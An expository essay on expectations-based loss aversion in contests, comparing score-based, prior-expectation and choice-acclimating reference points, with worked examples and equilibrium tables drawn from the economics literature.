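# Expectations-based loss aversion and the salience of reference points in effort provision

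## Loss aversion, expectations and contests

Loss aversion is the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes a gain of the same size. Economists have used it to explain why investors hold on to falling shares, why consumers buy expensive insurance against small mishaps, and how hard people work when something is at stake. Its effect in competition is less clear. When two equally able contestants are near the end of a close match, the one behind may try harder because she faces a loss and wants to escape it, or the one ahead may try harder because she has a lead to lose while her rival only has one to gain. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025) present both arguments in *Varying reference-point salience*. They liken the leader to the owner in the endowment effect, the finding that people who own an object value it more than potential buyers do.

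Both intuitions assume that losses hurt more than equal gains please, but they differ on the reference point, the level from which a person feels an outcome as a gain or a loss. If contestants compare their position with a tied score, the one who is behind is already experiencing a loss. If they compare the result with what they expected, defeat would be a loss for the one who expected to win.

### How much more a loss weighs

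Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, whereas in standard economics they judge their total wealth. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) set out a later version, in which the curve that turns money into felt value is steeper below the reference point than above it, which is loss aversion. The curve also flattens with distance from the reference point, so the step from losing $10 to losing $20 feels larger than the step from losing $1,010 to losing $1,020. This is called diminishing sensitivity. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average pattern consistent with it. In prospect theory, people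 also overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones. Models of contests with loss-averse players usually leave out diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting, and use two straight lines that meet in a kink at the reference point.

λ is the ratio of the slope for losses to the slope for gains. With λ = 2, losing $10 hurts as much as winning $20 pleases. People are loss-averse if their λ is above 1 and loss-tolerant if it is below 1.

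*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collects 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. It puts the mean at 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Before that, researchers mostly used 2.25. According to the 2021 working paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, that number was the median among 25 graduate students who chose between lotteries without being paid for their choices. The new mean is close to the old figure and rests on far more data, but the estimates vary a good deal. A tail of very high values pulls the mean above the median, which is 1.69. A meta-analysis by Walasek and colleagues, which re-estimated λ from the raw data of 17 articles, found a value of only 1.31.

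Measured loss aversion also depends on whom researchers ask. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered people a coin flip that would win them $10 or lose them $12. The bet loses money on average, and a loss-averse person should refuse it. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 60 percent accepted, compared with 28 percent of undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who tried to predict the results were accurate about the students but expected only 30 percent of the general population to accept. A love of gambling does not explain the gap, because only 39 percent of the representative sample preferred a 50 percent chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. Using longer sequences of questions, Chapman and colleagues classed about half of Americans as loss-tolerant.

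Variation in loss aversion complicates predictions about effort in contests, because the gain-loss part of every prediction in this literature changes sign if λ, the coefficient of loss aversion, is below 1. Laboratory experiments usually recruit students, among whom loss aversion is common, so they test the theory fairly. It is much less clear what to assume about professional athletes, who resemble neither students nor the general public.

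### What people measure from

The oldest candidate for the reference point is the status quo, or what a person has now. Another is a goal, such as par for a golfer or a daily earnings target for a taxi driver. In a match, the rival's score is an obvious candidate. The last is the person's own expectation. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) is the central work on expectations as reference points.

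Kőszegi and Rabin's case for expectations as the reference point rests largely on examples in which the status quo wrongly predicts how people feel. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 feels a loss, even though she is $50,000 better off than before. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, though neither has lost anything she owned. Kőszegi and Rabin also point out that nearly all the experiments supporting the status quo involved people who expected to keep what they had, so those experiments cannot distinguish between the two reference points.

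Goals may also be expectations. A taxi driver who usually makes about $200 a day will have a target near $200, and a higher one on a holiday when she expects to make more. Kőszegi and Rabin use this to explain two findings that look inconsistent. Drivers tend to stop early after an unexpectedly good morning, but workers with flexible hours are more likely to work on days when they know in advance that pay will be high.

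Expectations may not be the only reference point, and Kőszegi and Rabin themselves call their assumption extreme. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, mention contest models in which players compare their reward with the share they think they deserve, or with the most common payoff in their group. In a real match, possible reference points can easily conflict. A strong favourite who trails by a point at half-time is behind when measured against her rival's score, but she may still expect to win.

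### The value of a prize that may not come

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person's utility has two parts. The first is the material payoff, the ordinary value of what she gets. The second is gain-loss utility, which comes from comparing what she gets with what she expected and has a weight η relative to the material payoff. An expectation is usually a spread of possible outcomes, so she compares the actual outcome with each of them, weighted by how likely she thought it was. If she expected either $0 or $100 and receives $50, she feels a gain relative to the $0 and a loss relative to the $100.

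Apply this to a contest with a single prize worth V and nothing for the loser. Let q be the prior expectation, the probability of winning that the contestant held before she chose her effort, and let P be her actual winning probability given the efforts chosen. Her utility is

U = PV + η[P(1 − q)V − λ(1 − P)qV] − cost of effort.

The first term is the material payoff. Inside the brackets, the first item covers the cases in which she wins and compares winning with the defeat she thought possible. The second covers the cases in which she loses and compares losing with the win she thought possible, and λ multiplies it because it is a loss. The cost of effort is outside the brackets. Ryvkin and Wu (2024), in *The psychology of prizes*, justify this on the ground that a contestant bears the cost up front and with certainty, so it is neither better nor worse than she expected.

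Suppose the prize is $100, η is 1 and λ is 2, and the contestant correctly expects a 60 percent chance of winning. Her expected material payoff is $60. The pleasant comparison has a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which adds $24. The painful comparison has the same weight, 0.4 × 0.6, but counts double, which subtracts $48. This leaves her with $36 before the cost of effort. A sure payment of $36 that she fully expected would be worth as much to her.

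When the expectation matches the actual chance of winning, as it does in this example, the formula simplifies to V[P − θP(1 − P)] minus the cost of effort. Here θ = η(λ − 1) is the strength of loss aversion, the single number that drives effort in these models. The deduction θP(1 − P) is zero when the result is certain and largest when the chances are even, so the contestant dislikes uncertainty about the prize. This is a form of disappointment aversion, meaning loss aversion around the expected payoff. Older models of disappointment, by Bell, by Loomes and Sugden, and by Gul, reduce the expectation to a single number instead of keeping the whole distribution.

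The meta-analytic λ of about 2 can't be put straight into this formula, because it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the formula's λ. The usual estimates come from models with gains and losses only. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a dollar also has its ordinary value, so gaining one raises utility by 1 + η and losing one lowers it by 1 + ηλ. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the ratio of the loss to the gain is only 1.5. An observed ratio of 2 with η = 1 requires λ = 3, which gives θ = 2.

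Once θ exceeds 1, a contestant may prefer no chance of winning to a small chance. At θ = 2, for example, a 20 percent chance of the $100 prize is worth 100 × (0.2 − 2 × 0.16), or minus $12. In their 2007 follow-up, *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin defend this preference as an extreme form of something real, citing the idea that a slim hope of release can make prison harder to bear. They also show that θ is above 1 whenever the observed ratio is at least two to one. Many contest models nevertheless assume that θ is at most 1, including the 2024 tournament model by Ryvkin and Wu. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but fits poorly with the estimates.

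### When the expectation settles

The formula does not specify whether q changes when the contestant changes her effort. Suppose the same contestant, who expected a 60 percent chance of winning, eases off and her chance drops to 50 percent. If her reference point is still her prior expectation, q stays at 0.6. Her utility before the cost of effort is then 50 + 20 − 60 = $10, down from $36, because when she loses, she still compares the result with the 60 percent chance she had expected. If her reference point is choice-acclimating, meaning that it has adjusted to her own choice by the time the result arrives, q falls to 0.5 along with P. Her utility is then 50 + 25 − 50 = $25. Easing off lowers her utility by $26 in the first case but only $11 in the second, because in the second her expectation has also fallen.

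Kőszegi and Rabin choose between the two versions by timing. They use the prior expectation when people decide shortly before the outcome, and the choice-acclimating one when people commit themselves long in advance. They stress that feelings adjust more slowly than beliefs. Someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that it will not arrive believes the news at once, but still feels the loss five minutes later. A worker whose bonus arrives months after the work has had time to adjust. A golfer's putt is over in seconds, so the prior expectation seems the better description. Kőszegi and Rabin do not say how long the adjustment takes, and they count this as a weakness of the theory.

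They close the model by assuming that people predict their own behaviour correctly, which leads to three equilibrium concepts. In a personal equilibrium, a person wants to carry out her plan given that she expected to carry it out. A preferred personal equilibrium is the plan with the highest expected utility among those she would carry out. In a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, she chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, knowing that her expectations will adjust to her choice. In equilibrium, q equals P under all three concepts, but under the first two she takes q as fixed when she decides how hard to try.

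Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the effect of a fixed expectation with a shopper who hopes to get a pair of shoes for free and then faces a positive price. Suppose the shoes are worth $100 to her, and keep η = 1 and λ = 2. If she had expected a 20 percent chance of getting them free, she will pay up to about $73. If she had expected an 80 percent chance, she will pay up to about $93, because going without them now feels more like a loss. They call this the attachment effect. People in a contest give up effort for a prize much as the shopper gives up money for shoes, so the idea carries over readily to contests.

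### Contests, and how to study them

A contest is a competition for a prize in which players spend effort they cannot recover. Theorists use several versions, which differ in how effort determines who wins. In an all-pay contest, the player who exerts the most effort wins for certain. Evenly matched players in such a contest choose their efforts at random from a range in equilibrium, because a rival could beat any known level of effort by working slightly harder. In a lottery contest, or Tullock contest, each player's chance of winning equals their share of total effort, so a player who puts in 60 units against a rival's 40 wins 60 percent of the time. In a rank-order tournament, a model that goes back to Lazear and Rosen, each player's output is effort plus a random shock, and prizes follow the ranking of outputs. An extra hour of work raises a player's chance of winning by less when luck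 plays a larger role.

People in a contest have to notice a reference point before it can affect them. Salience is how strongly information draws attention, and it matters most when a status quo, a goal and a rival's score are all available at once. Krumer and colleagues argue that a reference point triggers loss aversion only if it is salient enough, and test this using a rule change in ski jumping that made one qualifying rank easier to recognise as the cutoff.

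Several studies of athletes use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, where chance largely decides the side. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether being behind at half-time spurs a basketball team on. Comparing all trailing teams with all leading teams would mislead, because trailing teams are worse on average, but teams that trail by one point and teams that lead by one point are nearly alike. The researcher plots the share of games won against the half-time margin, fits one line to the trailing teams and another to the leading teams, and looks for a jump between the lines at the cutoff. A bigger lead would produce a smooth rise anyway, but a sudden break suggests that being ahead or behind matters in itself. The method fails if teams can place themselves precisely on one side of the cutoff, or if something else also changes there. Even when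 it works, it measures the effect only in close games.

Such studies also rarely observe effort. Researchers can look up how far a ski jumper flew or whether a golfer holed a putt, but not how hard either tried, so they use performance as a proxy for effort. Luck affects performance, but it tends to average out over many attempts. A bigger problem is that loss aversion can also change how people play. Ryvkin and Wu's 2024 paper cites evidence that athletes and team managers choose safer, and ultimately worse, strategies when they are ahead. It also cites a study of multiple-choice exams that give partial credit for blank answers, in which loss-averse students avoided guessing and did worse. A leader whose results slip may therefore be trying as hard as ever but playing too cautiously. In ski jumping, which depends on technique and split-second coordination, trying harder does not necessarily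 produce a longer jump.

Win rates are even harder to interpret because they depend on both players. Contest researchers call it a discouragement effect when a player's effort falls because the rival works harder or leads. If leaders win more often than their ability would predict, they may be working harder to protect their lead, or the players behind them may have given up.

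## How the reference point decides who has the stronger incentive

A contestant's incentive to exert extra effort depends on how much the effort raises her chance of winning and on how much she values a higher chance, which loss aversion affects. The effect of loss aversion is easiest to isolate when her rival's effort is fixed and each unit of her own effort adds the same amount to her chance of winning, whatever that chance already is. Gill and Prowse (2012), in *A Structural Analysis of Disappointment Aversion in a Real Effort Competition*, built a laboratory contest of this kind, in which each extra point a player scored raised her chance of winning by one percentage point. If she cared only about the prize and the cost of effort, that percentage point would be worth 1 percent of the prize to her, whether she was the favourite or the underdog. Any difference in incentive between equally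 able contestants here has to come from the reference point.

### Measuring from the score

In *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, Berger and Pope (2009) propose that contestants measure themselves against the opponent's score during the match, so whoever is behind is already in the domain of losses and tries harder. They use this idea to explain why basketball teams slightly behind at half-time win more often than expected.

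They give the argument in words, but it is easy to write down a simple version. Suppose the contestant cares about the final margin in points. Each point of a winning margin adds 1 to her utility, each point of a losing margin subtracts λ, and a unit of effort improves the margin by one point. The extra point is worth 1 if she finishes ahead and λ if she finishes behind. Since she finishes ahead with probability P, its expected value is

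P + λ(1 − P) = 1 + (λ − 1)(1 − P).

With λ = 2, the incentive is 1.4 for a contestant with a 60 percent chance of winning and 1.6 for one with a 40 percent chance. The contestant who is behind has the stronger incentive because an extra point is more likely to narrow a defeat than to widen a victory.

This works only if she cares about the margin. If she cares only about winning or losing, and her reference point is a tie, then winning is a gain and losing is a loss whether she is leading or trailing. The distance between the two outcomes is the same in either position, so her incentive is too.

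The formula also does not easily produce a sudden change at half-time. Suppose a one-point lead gives a team a 52 percent chance of winning and leaves its opponent with 48 percent. The formula then gives values of 1.48 and 1.52, which differ by less than 3 percent. The kink is at a final margin of zero, and the uncertainty of the second half smooths it out. A jump between teams trailing by one point and teams leading by one point would require players to feel the half-time deficit itself as a loss, almost as if the match had ended there.

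At the other extreme, a contestant with a 5 percent chance of winning gets a value of 1.95, so those with the least chance would try hardest. Diminishing sensitivity would work against this, since a point matters less when the score is far from tied. Berger and Pope make their claim only for small deficits.

### Measuring from a prior expectation

Now suppose the contestant compares the result with her prior expectation q, which nothing she does now can change. If she wins, she gets the prize V plus a gain of η(1 − q)V, because she had thought defeat possible. If she loses, she gets nothing and feels a loss of ηλqV. Winning instead of losing is therefore worth

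V[1 + η(1 − q) + ηλq] = V[1 + η + θq].

If the prize is $100, η = 1 and λ = 2, then θ = 1. For a favourite who expected a 60 percent chance of winning, winning is worth $140 and losing is worth −$120, a difference of $260. For an underdog who expected a 40 percent chance, winning is worth $160 and losing is worth −$80, a difference of $240. The favourite has the stronger incentive because raising the expected chance from 40 to 60 percent lowers the value of winning by $20 but makes losing $40 worse.

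This is the attachment effect from the shoe shop. Kőszegi and Rabin show that getting the shoes is worth between 1 + η and 1 + ηλ times their ordinary value, depending on how firmly the shopper expected to get them, and the same limits apply to winning a contest. With these numbers, a contestant who was certain of winning has a stake 50 percent larger than one who was certain of losing. The difference is only about 8 percent between contestants who expected a 60 percent and a 40 percent chance of winning.

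It makes no difference here whether the favourite compares the result with the whole distribution she expected or just with its average. Her average expected payoff was $60, so winning puts her $40 above it and losing puts her $60 below it, the same gain and loss as when she compares with the whole distribution. In the working paper version, Gill and Prowse (2010) point out that the two approaches coincide in their contest, where money and gain-loss utility are both linear and a player can only win the prize or get nothing.

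### Measuring from an expectation that adjusts

If the reference point is choice-acclimating, q moves with P, and utility is V[P − θP(1 − P)] minus the cost of effort. A small increase in P is then worth

V[1 + θ(2P − 1)]

per unit of probability. With the same numbers, this is $120 at a 60 percent chance and $80 at a 40 percent chance. Without loss aversion, it would be $100 at both. Loss aversion therefore raises effort when P is above one half, lowers it when P is below one half, and has no effect on the incentive at exactly one half.

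A loss-averse player dislikes uncertainty about the prize. The deduction for loss aversion, θVP(1 − P), rises and falls with the variance of her payoff, V²P(1 − P), which is highest at even odds. With θ = 1 and V = $100, the deduction is $9 when her chance of winning is 10 or 90 percent, $24 at 40 or 60 percent, and $25 at 50 percent. A favourite who works harder makes the result more certain, which reduces the deduction as well as improving her chance of the prize. An underdog who works harder makes the result less certain, so a larger deduction offsets part of her gain.

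Ordinary risk aversion could not produce this pattern. With only two possible outcomes, a curved utility function for money changes how much better winning is than losing, but by the same amount at every P. Gill and Prowse mention this briefly, but it matters for experiments because it means that risk aversion alone cannot explain a response to one's own chance of winning.

We can also get this answer by starting from the prior expectation and subtracting the effect of the adjustment. With q fixed at 0.6, a higher chance was worth $260 per unit of probability. When q rises along with P, the contestant also expects more, which makes winning less pleasant and losing more painful. This reduces the value by ηV[P + λ(1 − P)], or $140 at P = 0.6, which leaves $120. At P = 0.4, the reduction is $160, and $240 minus $160 leaves $80. The 1.4 and 1.6 are the same factors as in the score margin, but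 here they are subtracted. Raising the reference point hurts a person as much as moving up toward it would help, and it hurts most when she is likely to end up below it.

The table compares the three cases with η = 1 and λ = 2. The percentages are values of q in the prior-expectation row and values of P in the other two rows.

| Reference point | Value of a small improvement | At 60% | At 40% | Without loss aversion | Stronger incentive |
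|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score margin, kink at zero | 1 + (λ − 1)(1 − P) per point | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1 | The player behind |
| Prior expectation | V[1 + η + θq] per unit of probability | 2.6V | 2.4V | 2V | The player who expected to win |
| Choice-acclimating expectation | V[1 + θ(2P − 1)] per unit of probability | 1.2V | 0.8V | V | The player more likely to win |

The score-margin figures are in points and the others are in units of the prize, so the figures are best compared within a row. The prior-expectation figures are large because winning counts both as a prize and as a gain, even for someone with λ = 1. When the expectation adjusts, that gain cancels against the equally likely loss, and only the excess weight on losses remains.

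Both versions of the expectations model give the favourite the stronger incentive, but they differ in how loss aversion affects the underdog's effort. With a prior expectation, loss aversion raises her effort, though by less than it raises the favourite's. With an expectation that adjusts, it lowers her effort.

The choice of reference point can change which player has the stronger incentive when a favourite falls behind. Suppose her chance of winning was 80 percent before the match and is now 40 percent, while her rival's has risen from 20 percent to 60. If both measure from the score, the values are 1.6 for her and 1.4 for the rival. If they measure from their prior expectations, the values are 2.8V and 2.2V, so the favourite has the stronger incentive in both cases. If they measure from expectations updated during the match, the values are 0.8V and 1.2V, and the rival has the stronger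 incentive. A comeback by a trailing favourite therefore can't show whether players measure from the score or from their prior expectations. A trailing underdog would be more informative, because she has the stronger incentive if players measure from the score, while the leader has it if they measure from either kind of expectation.

### What she expected and what she sees

The last two models are both called "expectations-based loss aversion," so it is easy to attribute one model's predictions to the other. The models differ most clearly when a contestant sees her rival's effort before choosing her own.

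With a prior expectation, the stake is V[1 + η + θq], which does not include the rival's effort. If P is linear in effort, the rival's effort also doesn't change how much an extra unit of her own effort raises P. Seeing the rival work hard therefore does not change her best effort, even though the rival's effort lowers her chance of winning. Gill and Prowse stress that this holds for loss aversion around any fixed reference point, including one set by a prior expectation. News of a strong opponent will reduce her effort if it arrives early enough to lower q, but not if it arrives a moment before she starts.

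With a choice-acclimating expectation, a player's reference point depends on both players' efforts. When her rival works harder, her probability of winning, P, falls. This lowers the marginal value of raising P, V[1 + θ(2P − 1)], so she works less. What she expected before seeing her rival's effort doesn't affect her choice. If she can't see that effort, she responds to her belief about it instead.

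Suppose the prize is $100, θ is 1, each unit of effort adds one percentage point to the contestant's chance of winning, and e units of effort cost 0.05e² dollars. Against a rival who puts in 10 units, her best effort is also 10. Against a rival who puts in 20, her best effort falls to 7.5, and her chance of winning falls to 37.5 percent. If θ is 2, her best effort against that second rival is only about 3.3. Gill and Prowse show that, with quadratic costs, the contestant responds more strongly to her rival's effort as either the prize or θ grows. If the cost of effort rises too slowly relative to the prize and θ, moderate effort is no longer the best choice, and she does either as much or as little as possible.

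This contrast depends on the linear link between effort and P. In a lottery contest, a rival's effort changes how much one's own effort raises the chance of winning, even if nobody is loss-averse. If both players put in 40 units, one more unit raises a player's chance by about 0.63 percentage points. If the rival puts in 80 instead, the same unit adds only about 0.56. A player who eases off may just be responding to this smaller gain, so the discouragement effect alone is not evidence of loss aversion.

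### When not competing is better

An underdog whose expectation adjusts may want to stay out entirely if θ is above 1. Before the cost of effort, her chance is worth VP[1 − θ(1 − P)], which is negative when

P < 1 − 1/θ.

At θ = 1.5, any chance of winning below one third is worth less than no chance. At θ = 2, the threshold is one half, so every underdog would rather stay out, and a player with even odds values the contest at zero before counting her effort. The worst position at θ = 2 is a 25 percent chance of winning, which is worth minus $12.50 for a $100 prize.

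Below 25 percent, she would want a lower chance even if she didn't mind the effort. Between 25 and 50 percent, a better chance makes her better off, so she may try if she can't leave, but she would still prefer to leave. To get rid of the disappointment, she has to be out of the contest. Making no effort might not be enough, because in a contest with luck she could still win, and she would go on hoping.

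Ryvkin and Wu give the example of an academic who decides at the start of the year not to pursue a teaching award because he anticipates the disappointment of failing. They also consider paying the contestant who comes last. If staying out pays nothing and the top prize is $100 more than the bottom one, a bottom prize of $12.50 makes up for the disappointment at any chance of winning when θ = 2. A contestant may still stay out because of the effort.

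With a fixed reference point, by contrast, a higher chance of the prize is always worth something, and under a prior expectation it is worth at least V(1 + η). Kőszegi and Rabin prove more generally that a person who takes her reference point as given never chooses an option that offers a worse chance at every level of payoff. She may still stay home because the effort outweighs the benefit, but she won't do it to keep her hopes down.

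Real contests often involve both kinds of decision. Someone who signs up for a race months ahead has time to adjust her expectations, but by the last lap they are probably fixed. The same loss-averse person could therefore be reluctant to enter and then work unusually hard once she is in.

At θ = 2, which is roughly what the usual estimates imply when η is 1, the formula predicts that no underdog would ever enter a contest by choice. That looks far too strong, given how many people enter competitions they will probably lose. Kőszegi and Rabin do cite experiments by Gneezy, List and Wu in which people valued a risky prospect at less than its worst possible outcome, but they also give two reasons why the effect may be weaker in practice. Diminishing sensitivity limits the pain of missing a larger prize, and people may fail to foresee how much entering will raise their hopes. Many entrants also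 overrate their chances or enjoy competing, and the formula leaves out both.

### The "more to lose" argument

Krumer and colleagues argue that a contestant who expects to win will work harder than one who expects to lose, because the first has more to lose than the second has to gain. If expectations are the reference point, a defeat the pessimist fully expected isn't a loss to her, so she doesn't have the stronger incentive that a rival intuition gives her, which is to work harder to avoid a loss.

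In the model, the optimist suffers a penalty d if she loses, and the pessimist gets a bonus u if she wins. The optimist's stake is the prize V plus d, and the pessimist's is V plus u. The model's assumption that d is larger than u follows from the prior-expectation formula if the optimist is certain of winning (q = 1) and the pessimist is certain of losing (q = 0). In that case, d = ηλV and u = ηV, so d is λ times u. For a $100 prize with η = 1 and λ = 2, the stakes are $300 and $200.

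Certainty is a strong assumption for two equally able players, though. In the all-pay contest that Krumer and colleagues use, these stakes would make the optimist win two times out of three, so both players would have been wrong. If their expectations are corrected to two thirds and one third, the stakes become about $267 and $233, and the pessimist's chance of winning rises to about 44 percent. If this correction continues until expectations match the odds, both players end up at 50 percent and the difference in incentive disappears. At these values of η and λ, then, this mechanism can enlarge an advantage that exists for some other reason, but it can't create one between equal players unless a mistaken belief lasts until the contest is over. If both players are overconfident and each expects a 70 percent chance of winning, neither has more to lose than the other.

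The argument also requires that the favourite's expectation rise before she chooses her effort and that easing off not lower it before the result arrives. If easing off does lower it, she still has the stronger incentive, but only because working harder makes the result more certain. The underdog's effort then falls below what it would be without loss aversion, an effect that the phrase "more to lose" doesn't convey.

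Krumer and colleagues' comparison with the endowment effect has a similar limit, because a leader resembles an owner only if she expects to keep the lead. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that merchants do not feel an intended sale as a loss of stock, and they cite a field experiment by List in which experienced sports-card collectors showed a much smaller endowment effect than inexperienced ones. A weak player who has taken a surprise lead and expects to be overtaken is more like the merchant. The favourite, though behind, may still regard the win as something she already has and could lose.

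The argument also assumes narrow framing, which means that the contestant judges this contest separately from everything else that is uncertain in her life. Gill and Prowse make this assumption explicitly in their model. Kőszegi and Rabin calculate how much someone in their model would pay to avoid a coin flip for $100 that she had expected to face. With no other risk, she would pay $48. If she also faced an unavoidable risk of about $100 and judged the two together, she would pay about $9, and with a background risk of about $1,000 she would pay almost nothing. Similarly, if an athlete thinks about her winnings for the whole season, losing one event changes a total that was already uncertain. How much she feels the loss then depends more on how her season compares with her expectations than on whether she was the favourite that day.

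Finally, the argument treats effort as an ordinary cost, which is reasonable if the contestant works about as hard as she expected to. But a favourite who expected an easy win may have to work much harder than she planned, and she may feel the extra effort as a loss too. Kőszegi and Rabin call the equivalent for shoppers the comparison effect: someone who hoped for a low price is less willing to pay a high one. If the same rule applies to effort, then with η = 1 and λ = 2 each unexpected unit of effort costs her 50 percent more than a planned one. If she expected a 60 percent chance of winning, her stake in winning is only about 8 percent larger than that of a rival who expected 40 percent. She may well ease off first even though she has more to lose.

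## What happens when all contestants are loss-averse

The analysis so far holds the rival's effort fixed. When both contestants are loss-averse, each also reacts to the other. If the favourite works harder, an underdog with a choice-acclimating expectation works less, and the favourite may then have less reason to work. In *Expectations-based loss aversion in contests*, Fu, Lyu and colleagues (2022) solve for the outcome in a lottery contest with any number of unequal players and choice-acclimating expectations. They find that stronger players win more often than they would without loss aversion, fewer players stay active, and total effort falls, although an individual player's effort can rise or fall.

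### Two unequal players

A small example shows how this works. Suppose two players value the prize differently, as they may in an earlier version of the paper, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expectation-Based Loss Aversion in Contests*. Each unit of effort costs one unit of money, and X is the two players' total effort. One more unit of effort raises a player's chance of winning by (1 − P)/X, and each unit of probability is worth V[1 + θ(2P − 1)] to her. She stops adding effort when the gain equals the cost, which means

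V(1 − P)[1 + θ(2P − 1)] = X.

In equilibrium this holds for both players, and their chances of winning add up to one. The table gives the solutions for a close contest and a lopsided one.

| Prize values | θ | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Favourite's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1 | 0 | 0.298 | 0.248 | 0.545 | 54.5% |
| 1.2 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.306 | 0.236 | 0.543 | 56.5% |
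| 2.5 and 1 | 0 | 0.510 | 0.204 | 0.714 | 71.4% |
| 2.5 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.187 | 0.699 | 73.3% |
| 2.5 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.504 | 0.144 | 0.648 | 77.8% |

In the close contest, the individual prediction still holds. The favourite works a little harder, the underdog eases off, and total effort drops by about half a percent. These changes come mostly from each player's own incentive rather than from the reaction to the rival. If the favourite had stayed at 0.298, the underdog would still have cut her effort to 0.239, and the favourite's extra effort lowers it only slightly further, to 0.236.

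In the lopsided contest, by contrast, the favourite's effort rises slightly at θ = 0.1, but at θ = 0.3 it is lower than it would be without loss aversion. By then the underdog has cut her effort by 29 percent, so extra effort does little to improve the favourite's chance of winning. In this two-player contest, a small amount of loss aversion raises the favourite's effort only if her chance of winning would otherwise be below 75 percent, but she wins more often whether her effort rises or falls.

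Loss aversion does not change effort when the two players are identical. Each wins half the time, so the term 2P − 1 is zero and θ drops out of the condition for optimal effort. If the prize is worth 1 to both, each exerts 0.25 units of effort whether θ is 0 or 0.3. Loss aversion still makes both players worse off, but neither can noticeably reduce the expected disappointment by changing her effort slightly.

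### More than two players

Suppose a third player, who values the prize at 0.7, joins the close contest. Without loss aversion, she competes and wins about 12 percent of the time. At θ = 0.3, she stays out. When her chance of winning is zero, loss aversion reduces the value of the prize in her first unit of effort by the fraction θ, from 0.7 to 0.49. This is less than the other two players' combined effort of 0.543, so even that first unit would leave her worse off. Fu and colleagues call such outcomes more elitist because fewer players compete and the strongest gain.

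Loss aversion also reduces spending among identical players when there are more than two, because each then has less than an even chance of winning. Four identical players competing for a prize worth 1 spend 0.75 in total without loss aversion and about 0.64 at θ = 0.3. Fallucchi and Trevisan (2024), in *Tullock contest with reference-dependent preferences*, show that as the number of identical players grows, their total spending approaches a share 1 − θ of the prize, if effort has a constant unit cost. Without loss aversion, it would approach the whole prize. In laboratory contests, however, people often spend more than standard theory predicts, so loss aversion moves the prediction further from the evidence. Fallucchi and Trevisan accept that something else, such as the joy of winning, must explain the overspending.

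The results of Fu and colleagues also cover only moderate loss aversion, with θ no higher than one third according to Fallucchi and Trevisan. With η = 1, a loss then hurts at most about 1.17 times as much as an equal gain pleases, far below the average ratio of almost 2 in the meta-analysis. Fallucchi and Trevisan extend the analysis to any θ below 1 when the cost of effort rises at least as fast as the square of effort, but the usual estimates imply values above even that range.

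### Hidden abilities

Contestants often don't know how good their rivals are. Mermer (2022), in *Over-workers and Drop-Outs in Competitions*, studies an all-pay contest in which each player knows her own cost of effort but only the distribution of everyone else's. Expectations are again choice-acclimating. The most able players expect to win and work harder than they would without loss aversion, while the least able work less. If θ is above 1, the least able put in no effort.

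Mermer's main example has three players, whose cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 1. With a single prize worth 1, her formula predicts that loss aversion of θ = 0.8 raises the effort of a player with the highest possible ability from about 1.55 to 1.66. It lowers the effort of a player with median ability, whose cost is 0.75, from 0.30 to 0.12. This player has only a one in four chance of being the best of the three, so she behaves as an underdog. Averaged over all abilities, effort falls from about 0.45 to 0.34.

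At θ = 1.5, the 58 percent of players with a cost above about 0.71 drop out because their chance of winning is below the one-third threshold calculated earlier. Two equal prizes of 0.5 would reduce the share who drop out to about 18 percent.

Mermer wants to explain why effort in many contests splits into two groups, with some people working very hard and others giving up. She cites an experiment by Müller and Schotter in which low-ability participants dropped out and high-ability ones tried too hard, and a study by Fershtman and Gneezy of school running races in which some children stopped once they clearly had no chance. The races are weak evidence for loss aversion, since a child who can't win has good reason to save her energy. An experiment by Schotter and Weigelt is stronger evidence, because participants with high effort costs dropped out even when they could expect not to lose money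 by competing. However, Mermer's model produces real dropouts only if θ is above 1. Boredom or a dislike of losing to others could also produce the same split.

### Getting what one deserves

*Fairness and Desert in Tournaments* (Gill and Stone, 2010) models players who compare their prize with what they think they deserve, which depends on how hard they worked relative to their rival. If two equally placed players put in equal effort, each deserves half the prize, but one gets all of it and the other nothing. Gill and Stone define a player's deserved reward as her expected payoff given both efforts. In a fair contest, her utility is then the same as that of a player with a choice-acclimating expectation.

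Their setting is a rank-order tournament, where the chance of winning depends on the difference between the players' efforts. With the numbers from the earlier example, the prize is $100, each unit of effort adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, and e units cost 0.05e² dollars. Two equal players each put in 10 units, with or without moderate loss aversion. If one has a head start of 10 percentage points, both still put in 10 units without loss aversion, but at θ = 1 the favourite puts in 13.3 and the underdog 6.7. Gill and Stone point out that Schotter and Weigelt also found that advantaged players worked harder, which standard theory does not predict for this kind of contest.

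Whether the players think the head start is deserved can also matter. If they compare the result with what they expected, only the odds count, and the efforts are 13.3 and 6.7 however the favourite got her head start. If they compare it with what they deserve and consider the head start wholly undeserved, the efforts are 11.7 and 8.3, because the favourite feels less cheated if she loses and the underdog feels entitled to more than her odds suggest. Gill and Stone propose using this difference to tell which comparison players make. An experimenter could keep the odds the same and vary whether the favourite earned her head start or got it by luck.

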